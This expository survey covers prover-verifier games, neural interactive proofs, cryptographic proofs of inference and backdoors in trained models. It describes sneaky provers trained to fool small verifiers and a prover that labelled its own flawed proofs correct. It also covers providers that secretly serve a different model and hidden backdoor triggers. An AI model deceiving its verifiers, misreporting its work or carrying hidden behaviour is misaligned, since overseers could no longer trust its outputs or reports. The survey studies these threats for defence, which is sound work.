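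If the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, they can get stuck with a verifier that ignores all messages and a prover that sends bad ones, because neither gains by changing its strategy alone.

The larger of their two experiments used 10 × 10 images of red and blue squares, each containing a 3 × 3 plus sign. The verifier had to check a claim that the plus was a certain colour. It could process only part of the image, so the prover's message had to indicate where to look. High accuracy during training would have proved little, because the verifier might have learned to recognise a "tell", a pattern in the prover's behaviour that happened to accompany false claims. The researchers therefore froze the verifier and attacked it, first by training the prover further and then by using a numerical optimiser to search directly for convincing messages.

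The frozen verifier rejected all of the first attacker's false claims and 99% of the second's. A verifier trained alongside a fully cooperative prover rejected none. The paper's tables call this measure precision, but it must be the share of false claims rejected, because a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero. Anil and colleagues add that there may still be hard-to-find false proofs that the verifier would accept.

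### A small verifier and a sneaky prover

Three years later, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI played the game with language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They wanted solutions that people could check easily, a property they call legibility. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways and became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Contractors who had 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

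The alternative was to train in rounds.

1. A small verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using an equal mix of both from earlier provers.
2. A much larger prover receives an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. The helpful prover earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones that it scores highly.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, return both models to their starting weights and repeat.

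Every problem had a known answer, so nobody had to judge the reasoning during training. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, but later ones might have a single flaw, such as an equation that misstated a sentence of the problem.

One version of the reward prioritised being right (or wrong, for the sneaky prover) over being convincing. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers then drifted into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking any mathematics. The version that worked best penalised any solution with a below-average score, right or wrong, which forced both provers to be convincing first.

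The size of the verifier mattered too. Training went well when pretraining the verifier had taken between 1/1,000 and about 1/60 of the compute used to pretrain the prover. At 1/10,000, training was unstable and the provers were weak. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high, but the verifier didn't become more robust and the solutions were hard to read. Perhaps a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. Poorly tuned training settings could also explain both failures.

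To measure robustness, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers that were always sneaky, using three different rewards, and counted the training steps they needed to fool each verifier. This count is a work factor. From the second round on, none of these attacks fooled verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 steps. Verifiers a thousandth of its size remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until round 4, the last. But the researchers stopped at 8,000 steps, and as with searches for jailbreaks, a failed search doesn't establish a minimum amount of work for a better one.

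The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds. By the end, these solutions were correct far more often than those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and were just as easy to check. Sneaky solutions also became harder for people to spot, but that result comes from a pilot study whose design the researchers call potentially flawed.

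The researchers were surprised that training against a small model helped people at all, and it doesn't always help. When they dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for a high score, the verifiers became somewhat harder to fool, but the contractors did no better. This result also came from a pilot with design flaws.

### The price of legibility

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts their accuracies at 60% and 80%, respectively. Kim and Lee tried a remedy that Kirchner and colleagues had suggested, in which one model solves the problem and a second rewrites the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. They used smaller models, with Llama-2-7b-chat as the prover and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier.

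| Model | Accuracy on grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by a translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the accuracy in the third row is almost the same as the solver's. The more important question is whether the translations are easier to check, and Kim and Lee ran no tests with people. They also point out that the single model had to write its proof without working through the problem first, which may explain some of its poor score. Because 43% of the answers the translator must preserve are wrong, its reward penalises it for making a wrong answer convincing.

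### Neural interactive proofs

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) tried to bring these games closer to the theory of interactive proofs, from which they came. They call a prover and verifier a valid proof system if the verifier accepts each true claim with probability at least 1 − ε_c and rejects each false one with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whatever the prover does, with ε_c + ε_s < 1. For example, if ε_c is 0.3 and ε_s is 0.4, true claims pass at least 70% of the time and false ones at most 40%. Repeating the exchange with fresh random questions widens that gap, just as setting several puzzles does for a CAPTCHA.

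Repetition helps only because the bound on the verifier's error holds in every run, whatever the prover does. If a trained verifier's weights make it accept a certain false proof, it will probably accept that proof every time.

The protocols differ in how many provers there are and how much they may say.

| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Problems it could decide in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| adp, from Anil and colleagues | One | One message from the prover | NP |
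| debate | Two opponents | Many messages | PSPACE |
| nip | One | Many messages | PSPACE |
| mnip | Two, questioned separately | Many messages | NEXP |

With two provers, the verifier can check claims about any problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time. This works because the verifier can question the provers separately and compare their answers. Other versions are zero-knowledge, meaning that the verifier learns only whether the claim is true, which might make it harder to copy a model by questioning it.

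Hammond and Adam-Day also found that the 2021 theory depends on restricting the players' strategies, for instance by making the prover deterministic. Without those restrictions, for some problems that have a valid protocol, the players can reach an equilibrium without finding a valid protocol, and can also find one without reaching an equilibrium.

The nip game uses worst-case losses to restore the link between equilibria and valid proof systems. Suppose a verifier is always fooled by one program in a thousand and is right about the rest. Its average error, which ordinary training lowers, is 0.1%, but its worst-case error is 100%. If the problem has a valid proof system and both players' losses depend on the worst case, the valid proof systems are exactly the approximate equilibria with the verifier moving first.

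However, nobody can compute a worst case over all possible inputs. Training on the average is good enough if the hardest examples in the data are about as hard as the hardest that exist, and if a verifier that does best on average also does nearly as well as possible on those examples. Neither condition is guaranteed. A third network could instead search for inputs on which the verifier fails, but it would have to be able to produce any possible input.

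In the first of two experiments, small networks had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points were the same apart from the names of the points. Verifiers trained with nip became nearly perfect, including some that couldn't solve the task alone. The other protocols didn't improve performance, mainly because this problem suits a verifier that can question a single prover.

The second experiment used GPT-4o as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, on Python programs that either met their specification or contained a planted bug. The median bug changed seven characters. After eight rounds of training, every protocol was modestly more accurate than a verifier trained alone, with nip and mnip gaining the most, around 11%. To estimate worst-case performance, Hammond and Adam-Day ran each test problem ten times and counted the problems the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols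 did much better than the lone verifier on this measure, and mnip did best.

That count is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring soundness, but it takes the worst case only over a set of test problems and the provers that training happened to produce. Soundness requires the worst case over all problems and all provers. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against reading their work as a guarantee of safety. They also worry that these games give a powerful model practice in misleading a weaker one.

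### A fixed verifier and a learned prover

If a trained verifier can't be proved sound, one option is to train only the prover. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) does this, using an ordinary algorithm with a proof of soundness as the verifier. Its example is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two numbers.

Suppose the numbers are 1,071 and 462, and the model outputs 21. It can prove the answer is correct by also giving −3 and 7. The verifier then makes two checks.

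1. Does 21 divide both numbers? It does, since 1,071 = 51 × 21 and 462 = 22 × 21.
2. Is −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 equal to 21? It is, since 3,234 − 3,213 = 21.

The first check shows that 21 is a common divisor. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides the left side of the second equation, so it divides 21 and cannot be larger than 21. A prover who claims 42 fails the first check. One who claims 7 passes the first check but cannot pass the second, because every sum of multiples of 1,071 and 462 is a multiple of 21. Even a prover with unlimited computing power and exact knowledge of how the verifier works could not pass both checks with a wrong answer.

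The model's ability is still measured only as an average over inputs. Amit and colleagues call a model β-self-proving if the verifier accepts its answers with probability at least β on inputs from a stated distribution. If the verifier wrongly accepts with probability at most s, the model is correct with probability at least β − s. Here s is zero. According to Paper Notes' summary of the work, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, the best version reached 96% after learning from accepted proofs annotated with intermediate steps.

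A user with a particular pair of numbers thus gets either an answer that is certainly right or a rejection, and can ask again after a rejection. Average accuracy gives no such guarantee. *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023) describes a transformer that found the right divisor for 84.7% of random pairs but had learned only 13 of the possible divisors up to 100. It worked from the last digits of each number, so it had learned only divisors built from 2 and 5, the prime factors of ten. It would probably have got 1,071 and 462 wrong every time, and nothing in its output would have warned the user.

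The prover can learn by imitating conversations that the verifier accepted, or by trial and error with acceptance as the reward. A badly trained prover may fail to prove true answers, but it can't make the verifier accept false ones. This requires someone to first write a sound verifier for the task.

For open-ended questions, a verifier's acceptance is only evidence that an answer is right, and the strength of that evidence has to be measured. The verdict may still help decide when a model should decline to answer. *Trust but Verify* (2026) tests this with off-the-shelf language models as prover and verifier, using the expert-level science questions of GPQA Diamond.

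### Critics of critics

Mathematical proofs in ordinary language fall in between, since they have a definite standard of correctness but no simple algorithm to apply it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade such proofs. Experts first scored a set of model-written proofs, giving 1 to those that were complete and rigorous, 0.5 to those with minor gaps and 0 to those with fatal errors. The verifier had to list the problems it found in a proof and give a score, and its reward depended on how close that score was to the experts'.

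This left a loophole, because a verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while citing flaws that did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second critic, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported problems were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by its rating. The average quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its proof scores. However, the meta-verifier also supplied those quality ratings, so the improvement was measured by the same model that had helped set the verifier's training reward.

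A prover was then trained on the verifier's scores. At first it tended to label its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found errors, so about a quarter of its reward was made to depend on assessing its own work honestly.

As the proofs improved, experts could no longer keep up with the grading, and in the last two rounds of training the verifier and meta-verifier replaced them entirely. The verifier wrote many critiques of each proof, and the meta-verifier voted on whether the reported problems were real. If no reported problem survived, the proof was labelled correct. A proof with an error that neither model could detect would therefore have entered the training data labelled correct. Shao and colleagues report that quality checks found good agreement with expert judgement.

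Human experts judged that the finished system had solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition, it scored 118 points out of 120, while the best human score was 90. For hard problems, it refined a pool of proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or it reached the limit of 16 rounds.

If each of the 64 checks has an independent 10% chance of noticing a particular kind of error, about one in 850 proofs with that error will pass them all. The search can produce up to 8,256 proofs of a single problem (64 at the start and 512 in each round), so if all of them had an error that subtle, about ten would pass. The checks are also unlikely to be independent. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) finds that the share of proofs on which a grader's verdicts all agree falls only slowly as the number of verdicts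 rises from one to seven. This suggests that a grader mostly repeats its earlier verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

In this search, one model both writes and checks the proofs. Whether that makes the checking less accurate seems to depend on the model. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), OpenAI's o3 judged 81% of its own proofs correctly and 92% of those by a Gemini model. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 91% of its own correctly and 89% of o3's. Difficulty wouldn't explain all of o3's 11-point gap, even if its proofs were harder to judge, because Gemini's accuracy on them was only 2 points lower than on its own.

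### From the provers in training to all provers

Soundness must hold for every false statement and every prover. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sorts earlier work on a similar basis, by whether a guarantee limits false acceptance for every prover strategy or only limits average error over a set of tasks. A tester can draw statements at random, which supports a claim about nearly every statement, but there is no comparable way to draw a random prover. An attacker finds a strategy by searching, and can search for longer than the tester did.

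Adversarial training, in which the verifier learns from each successful attack, makes that search longer. Kirchner and colleagues trained their verifiers this way in rounds, and the verifiers also better resisted kinds of attack that hadn't been used to train them. But Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that defences for image classifiers used the same idea for a decade with limited success.

A developer could also limit what the prover may say. In the image game, a 3 × 3 plus sign has 64 possible positions. If the prover could send only one of those positions, a tester could try all 64 messages on each image. If none of them fooled the verifier on any of 3,000 random images with false claims, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of such images have any message that would fool it. This bound holds for any prover, but the verifier could still be fooled on some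 images. Trying every message is infeasible for ordinary language, because a message of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10^400 possible forms.

Limiting the prover's computation would correspond to computational soundness. Kirchner and colleagues partly do this by requiring soundness only against provers of the same model family as the helpful one. A guarantee would also need a reduction to a problem assumed to be hard. No such reduction is known for a trained network, and finding one seems difficult because nobody designed the network's mistakes.

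Keeping the verifier secret makes the search harder in practice. The sneaky provers received the verifier's score for every attempt, whereas a prover in use might get one try and never receive the score. But a verifier's weights are a poor secret key because they aren't random. An attacker could practise on a similar model trained on similar data, which may make many of the same mistakes.

The most promising approach is to include a provably sound check in the verifier. If a claim must pass both a learned check and a provably sound one, the combination is at least as sound as the second, however bad the first is. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026), which studies the behaviour of very small computer programs, uses such a system. A language model drafts informal proofs and scores them, and those that pass go on to Lean for the final check. The learned critic saves effort, and its mistakes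 can't cause a false theorem to be accepted, though someone still has to check that Lean was given the right theorem.

Sometimes it is possible to prove things about the trained network itself. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes small trained components that answer whether a chain of statements connects two people. Of 28 training runs, 23 learned the task. Each of these 23 components has a proof that it never gives a false "yes" on inputs of any size, and Lean has checked nine of the proofs. One of the five failures had answered 3,000 random test cases correctly when there was no limit on how long it could run. The proof procedure rejected it because it made errors on chains of four or more statements when limited to the number of steps it would get in use.

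These components are tiny compared with a language model, and their proofs take the input as given. How well the surrounding model turns a text into that input still has to be measured. AISI includes a broader version of this problem in its list of open questions. It asks which problems allow provable guarantees in prover-verifier games, and how well those problems match the ones people will want AI systems to solve. It also asks for practically important problems where such a game provably can't guarantee safety.

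## Proofs from a single AI and verifiable computation

Some claims about AI are exact enough that the verifier doesn't have to be learned. For example, "this network, given this prompt, produced this answer" is a claim about a long calculation, and cryptographers know how to check one without repeating it. Their theorems apply to neural networks just as they do to ordinary programs.

The attacker is now a company that runs a model on its own computers and misreports what it ran. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that the company could serve a smaller model than it advertises, or train on only part of the data a customer sent. The defender is the customer, who sees only the result.

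### Checking a calculation without repeating it

Early interactive proofs assumed a prover with unlimited computing power. In 2008, *Delegating Computation*, by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, gave a version in which the honest prover needs only polynomial time. The verifier's work is nearly proportional to the length of the input, but also grows with the depth of the calculation, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. This suits neural networks, which do enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel in a modest number of layers.

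The main tool is the sumcheck protocol, which tests a claim about the value of a huge sum. A toy example adds up g(x, y) = 3x + 2y + 5xy over the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1, with arithmetic modulo 101.

1. The prover claims that the sum is 15.
2. He adds up over y only and sends the result, 11x + 2. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 2 and 13, add up to 15.
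3. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 7. At that point 11x + 2 is 79, so the prover now has to show that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 79.
4. The prover sends g(7, y), which is 37y + 21. The verifier checks that 21 + 58 = 79 and picks a random number for y, say 4.
5. At that point 37y + 21 is 169, or 68 modulo 101. The verifier works out g(7, 4) himself and gets the same.

A prover who claims 20 has to send a different line in step 2, because the true one gives 15. Two different lines agree at no more than one number, so unless the verifier happens to pick that number out of 101, the prover is left with another false claim to defend. In real systems the verifier picks from many more numbers, about 2^124 in one recent case. A sum over 30 variables has a billion terms, but checking it takes only 30 rounds.

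In step 5, the verifier could use a short formula, but in a real calculation the terms come from the previous layer of the circuit. He therefore ends up with a claim about one value derived from that layer, which he settles with another sumcheck. He works back layer by layer to the input, which he has. His random numbers let him catch even a liar with unlimited computing power, so the soundness is statistical and needs no hardness assumption.

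### Commitments and succinct arguments

A customer usually doesn't have the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and the company may not want to reveal them. The company can instead commit to the weights using a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits. It hashes each piece of the weights, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left, and publishes the root. To reveal one piece out of a billion later, the company sends that piece with about 30 neighbouring hashes, less than a kilobyte. The customer uses them to recompute the root and checks that it matches the published one.

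To swap an entry after publishing the root, the company would need a collision, a pair of different inputs with the same hash. The reduction is immediate, because anyone who opens the same position in two different ways has produced a collision. The hardness assumption is that nobody can find one. For a good 256-bit hash function, the best known attack takes about 2^128 steps.

In 1992 Joe Kilian used Merkle trees to build succinct arguments, which are short proofs of any claim in NP. The prover rewrites the full proof in a redundant form, so that a proof of a false claim has errors in a noticeable share of its entries. The prover then commits to this version and opens a few entries that the verifier picks at random. The amount of communication depends on the security parameter and hardly at all on the length of the calculation. Soundness is only computational, since a prover with enough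 computing power could find collisions in the hash function.

### Turning a language model into a provable calculation

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a recent system of this kind, built at the company MoonMath.ai and published with its code. Solberg first had to define what the model computes. Ordinary inference (running a trained model) rounds its numbers, and the rounding depends on the order in which the software adds them. A rounding difference can change one word, which then changes every later word. Sable therefore uses an exact version of the model that works only with whole numbers.

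Matrix products are sums, so the sumcheck protocol can verify them directly. For other functions, such as exponentials, the prover shows that every input-output pair it used appears in a fixed table.

The arithmetic is modulo a prime p close to 2^31, which gives a dishonest prover two ways to cheat. First, the verifier can't distinguish 5 from 5 + p, so a prover could change a value by p and still pass. Solberg prevents this by proving that no honest intermediate value gets that large, and by having the proof enforce the limits. Second, a false pair in the table check would cancel out if it were used exactly p times. A run of 16,384 tokens (word pieces) needs about 700 billion lookups, hundreds of times p, so Sable splits them into batches smaller than p. Neither weakness involves collisions, so a system that left either one unfixed would be insecure even though the assumption it rests on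 is sound.

Solberg puts the soundness error at 2^-103, or 103 bits of security. Thirty of those bits come from a puzzle that takes about a billion hash computations to solve. An honest prover solves it once per proof, while a cheating prover has to solve it again for every attempt. At 10^18 attempts per second, 2^103 attempts would take about 300,000 years.

### What the proofs cost

Three papers from 2026 each report proving time, proof size and checking time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measures zkLLM, a 2024 system, as a baseline. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only randomly chosen parts of the calculation. The hardware ranges from a laptop to a data-centre processor, so the rows give orders of magnitude, not a ranking.

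| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seal, Then Sample* | GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters), partly proved | 28 s | 0.9 MB | 0.16 s |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B (7 billion) | 388 s | 0.2 MB | 2.4 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion), 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s |

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it, and Solberg estimates the cost of a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM per parameter and token. But its proofs are large, and each one leaks a little information about the weights. An observer could reconstruct a secret model from about 20,000 proofs, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

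FlashProve, a system that Anthropic published at about the same time, hides the weights. According to Solberg, it handles a model with 400 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token, at about 111 tokens a second on one processor. Its proofs are 18.8 MB. By default, though, each proof checks only one token of the answer.

Older estimates were much higher. *DiFR* (2025) repeats a calculation that a 2,000-token answer would need 23 days of commitments and 18 days of proving with zkLLM. The calculation multiplies the time for a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model by 2,000. But the company can commit to its weights once and reuse the commitment, and one proof can cover the whole answer because a single pass over the finished text computes the model's prediction at every position. Xia and colleagues list zkLLM's time for a pass over 2,048 tokens as 803 seconds, or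 about 13 minutes.

Short answers still take a long time per token to prove. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving a 16-token run on 32 processor threads took 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large. Going from 4 tokens to 32 multiplied the proving time by only about 1.8, evidently because much of the work concerns the weights, which don't change with the length of the text.

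Proving how a model was trained takes longer. Xia and colleagues cite two to four minutes for a single step of a light form of fine-tuning, about a thousand times as long as the step itself, and training takes many steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this by proving that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor picks. For a 13-billion-parameter model this takes about 131 seconds, although that figure is a sum of benchmarks of separate operations, not a measurement of a complete run.

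### Saving money by checking a sample

*Seal, Then Sample* divides the calculation into chunks and commits to the values at every boundary. The prover then proves the first chunk, the last chunk and a few random ones in between. For TinyLlama, a small model whose calculation was split into 47 chunks, proving the first, the last and five others took 22% of the time needed to prove all 47.

A provider who ran a different model throughout would certainly fail, because there would be false chunks everywhere. A more careful provider could pass off the answer to another prompt by running the first half of the network on the real prompt, then continuing with the values that the other prompt would have produced at that boundary. Both halves would be computed correctly, and only the chunk where they join would be false. The customer checks 5 of the 45 chunks in the middle, so the check catches this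 one time in nine.

A provider that cheats routinely has less than a 1% chance of getting 40 dishonest answers through undetected. That may be enough to deter a company from overcharging, but it is poor protection against a single important lie, which can go unnoticed like the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Here, however, the customer can pay for the full proof, which would expose the lie.

### What a proof of inference certifies

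A valid proof shows that the stated calculation, run on the committed weights and the given prompt, produced the stated output, but it doesn't show that the output is true. If the model's output names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the company can prove beyond reasonable doubt that the model produced that output, even though it is wrong.

The stated calculation may also differ from the one the customer has in mind. Solberg's proofs are about the whole-number version of each model. For Qwen2.5-32B, this version had the same first choice for the next token as the ordinary version at 86.3% of positions in a standard set of texts. For two other models, the whole-number version scored within 1.6 percentage points of the ordinary version on a general-knowledge test. The loss is small, but it has to be measured separately because the proof doesn't cover it.

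Exactly what the proof states also matters. Models usually pick each word partly at random, so a provider could generate ten answers and send the one he likes. Sable prevents this by deriving the randomness from a number that the customer supplies. It also proves that the answer ended where the model stopped. According to Solberg, FlashProve checks neither the randomness nor where the answer ended.

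The main safety use of proofs of inference may be to connect a model to its test results. If an evaluator has tested the model behind a certain commitment, the proofs show that customers are getting that model and not a cheaper or altered one. They don't establish how good the tests were.

OpenAI's alignment team recruited the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson in 2022, hoping that the major theorems on interactive proofs might show how a weak but trustworthy verifier could force a powerful AI to tell the truth. One of these is IP = PSPACE, the single-prover theorem that doubly-efficient debate could not use. Aaronson has described a wider obstacle, which is that all these theorems begin with a mathematical statement of the claim. Nobody has such a statement for "this AI will be nice and do what I want", and he suggests that finding one would be most of the problem. He still hopes the theorems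 will be useful.

### Why the proofs fail for human judgement

An obvious compromise is to define everything except the human part, so that the calculation consists of ordinary steps plus questions to a human oracle, as in doubly-efficient debate. But the standard proofs don't work if the calculation includes even one such question.

In the sumcheck example, x and y were supposed to be 0 or 1, but the verifier could replace them with 7 and 4 because he had a formula. Suppose instead that the 0s and 1s describe the features of a scientific study, and a person judges whether the study is sound. The person can judge any study that could exist, but setting the variable for the control group to 7 doesn't describe a study, so sumcheck fails. Kilian's method fails for a related reason. The prover can write down what the person supposedly answered, but the verifier can't tell a real answer from an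 invented one without asking the person.

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves a limit on checking calculations that can consult a random oracle, which assigns every possible question an independent random answer. For a calculation of t steps, no general method of proof lets the verifier ask the oracle a number of questions that grows more slowly than t, so he might as well do the calculation himself. This holds even if the prover and verifier can exchange messages over many rounds, and even if soundness is required only against provers with limited computing power. The proof constructs calculations whose result depends on oracle answers the verifier is unlikely to ask for, so he usually can't distinguish between two oracles that differ only in those answers.

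Other kinds of oracle allow short proofs. For example, if the oracle signs its answers, the prover can pass on the signatures and the verifier doesn't need to query the oracle itself. Signatures would stop an AI from inventing human judgements, but they wouldn't save human time, because a person would have to sign each judgement.

People are also not random oracles, since they tend to answer similar questions alike. So the theorem proves only that a method has to use some property of the judgements, or of the calculation that uses them. Short proofs involving human judgement may still be possible.

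### Calculations that tolerate a few wrong answers

*How to Avoid Debate*, which Kalai wrote with two colleagues at MIT and presented at the ICML conference in 2026, considers both proofs from a single AI and verifiable computation. The motive is that a proof from a single AI removes debate's need for two equally capable AIs, one of them honest.

The first condition is that the calculation must be ε-robust, which means its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change.

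1. The AI carries out the whole calculation, predicting each human answer. It commits to the full list of questions and answers with a hash tree.
2. It proves by Kilian's method that the calculation, run with the answers on this list, gives the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε places on the list at random. The AI opens them, and a person answers those questions. The verifier rejects if any answer differs.

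If at most a fraction ε of the list is wrong, robustness guarantees that the result is still right. If more is wrong, the probability that every spot check misses the errors is at most about 13.5%, and further checks reduce it quickly. With ε = 1%, a person has to answer 459 questions to catch a false result 99% of the time, whether the list has ten thousand entries or ten billion. Soundness depends on collisions being hard to find.

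The paper also has protocols that hold against a prover with unlimited computing power. They are harder to build because later questions may depend on earlier answers. After seeing what the verifier wants to check, the prover could then choose among several lists that differ slightly from the truth. To prevent this, the prover must send a checksum of every stage at the start. The verifier's work in these protocols increases with the number of judgements, but the number of questions it asks a person does not.

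In the debate on the three-level argument about published papers, Alice had to show 66 supporting subclaims out of 99 at every step. A liar must falsify at least 17 × 17 × 17 = 4,913 of the 970,299 judgements at the bottom, about 0.5%. Without Bob, the single-prover protocol needs roughly 910 human answers to catch the liar 99% of the time, compared with 293 in the debate. The AI also has to predict all 970,299 judgements, about eleven times as many answers as Alice gave.

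Whether human judgement meets the condition depends on how a task combines the judgements. *How to Avoid Debate* argues that a result isn't worth much if a few human errors could overturn it, so sensible tasks should be robust to such errors. But its opening example, a legal contract in which every passage must be correct, is not robust. If all 10,000 passages are correct, one wrong judgement changes the result from "acceptable" to "unacceptable".

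The paper suggests adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority, but this doesn't help with the contract. With five people per passage, the list has 50,000 answers, and three wrong ones on the same passage still reverse the result. The tolerated fraction of wrong answers is below 0.006%, so the protocol would need about 33,000 human answers, compared with 10,000 for reading every passage once. Asking more people per passage doesn't change this, because the list grows as fast as the number of errors needed to reverse the result.

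Redundancy would have to spread each fact over many different questions, as Kilian's rewriting does for proofs, and it isn't clear how to do that with questions people can answer. The condition suits verdicts that depend on an average. If a training signal only has to indicate whether more than 95% of the passages are fine, and 99% are, a few wrong answers won't change it. But the condition still fails for a contract close to the threshold, and the theorem requires robustness on every input.

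### Judgements that follow a polynomial

The second condition requires the oracle to be a polynomial of low degree but puts no limit on the calculation. The AI commits to a polynomial G that encodes all its questions and a polynomial F that encodes all the answers. It proves that the calculation gives the claimed result with these questions and answers. The verifier then picks a random number u, learns G(u) and F(u), and asks the oracle a single question, whether its answer to G(u) is F(u).

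One question is enough because two different polynomials agree at few points. If the degree is about a million and u is chosen at random from 2^128 numbers, a false F passes with probability about 2^-108. The security of the commitments depends on the hardness of a lattice problem called SIS, which is closely related to learning with errors.

It is hard to see how a person could take part in this protocol. G(u) is a random combination of all the questions, and it will almost never be a question in any language. The paper's more realistic example is a database such as the web, which fits the protocol because any table of 0s and 1s extends to a low-degree polynomial. But the value of that polynomial at a random point depends on the entire table, so someone the verifier trusts would have to read all of it to answer the verifier's one question.

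Kalai and her colleagues see the polynomial as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could imitate. A developer can already do this crudely by training a network to predict human verdicts and using it in place of the person. Because the network has weights, the ordinary proofs of inference apply and no oracle is needed. However, the proof then certifies only the network's prediction, and an attacker will look for inputs on which that prediction differs from the person's verdict.

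All of these protocols also assume that the verifier can describe the calculation he wants done, even if he can't carry it out. The open problems listed in *How to Avoid Debate* include handling tasks that nobody knows how to do and testing its protocols in practice.

### A proof system that accepted false statements

Random oracles also serve in this field as idealised hash functions. In sumcheck, the verifier has to send fresh random numbers, which is inconvenient for a company that wants to publish one proof for everybody. The Fiat–Shamir transform, from 1986, lets the prover generate these numbers by hashing everything it has sent so far. If the hash function behaved like a random oracle, the prover could not steer the numbers, and the proof would be sound. Sable uses this transform, and its error of 2^-103 assumes an ideal hash function.

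A real hash function is a short public program, so the calculation to be proved can include it. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) uses this to attack a widely studied argument that is based on the method of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum and is also used in practice. An attacker can write a calculation that works out in advance which random number the proof will use, then produces a wrong output that looks right at that point. In the toy example, this is like knowing that the verifier will pick 7 and sending a false line whose value at 7 is 79.

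The attack works for every choice of hash function. For any program and any desired output, the attacker can also write a second program that behaves identically on all inputs but has an accepted proof of the desired output. Testing a program's behavior won't reveal the attack, so the verifier has to control how the program is written.

The attack breaks the step from an ideal hash function to a real one, which no reduction had ever justified. It does so without finding a collision or solving a hard problem, and the interactive version, in which the verifier picks his own numbers, is as sound as before. *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm, Revisited* had already shown that, for many well-studied protocols, no black-box reduction can base this step on a standard testable assumption. Researchers also already knew of failures, but only in protocols designed to fail.

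In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Bruce Schneier considers the new cases still highly contrived and expects no practical breaks. He is probably right about proofs of inference, as long as the customer rather than the provider decides how to convert the model into a calculation. Sable uses a fixed public program for that conversion, which should leave a provider little room to plant a hash function. An auditor with more at stake can take part in the proof live and supply the random numbers, but the result will then convince only that auditor.

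## Hidden behaviour in trained models: when hardness helps the attacker

A proof of inference shows that a company ran the model it committed to, but that model may contain hidden behaviour. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical tax authority that hires a company to build a model for screening tax returns. The model classifies 90% of randomly chosen returns correctly, so the authority accepts it. But the company has also built in a secret list of people whose returns always pass. Researchers call such hidden behaviour a backdoor, and they call an input that activates it a trigger. The attacker is whoever altered the model, and the defender is whoever has to rely on it.

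An attacker who hides behaviour in a trained model has a secret, and a hard problem can protect that secret just as it protects the defender's secret in encryption. Hardness protects a debater with an obfuscated argument in a similar way. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions similar to learning with errors, some models have hidden behaviour that no efficient examiner can find.

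The defender can still try something easier than finding the behaviour in advance. He can check each input as it arrives, or repair the model's answers without knowing whether they are wrong.

### A game with a random trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats the checking of inputs as a game. The game involves a class of functions that output 0 or 1 for every input, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

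1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
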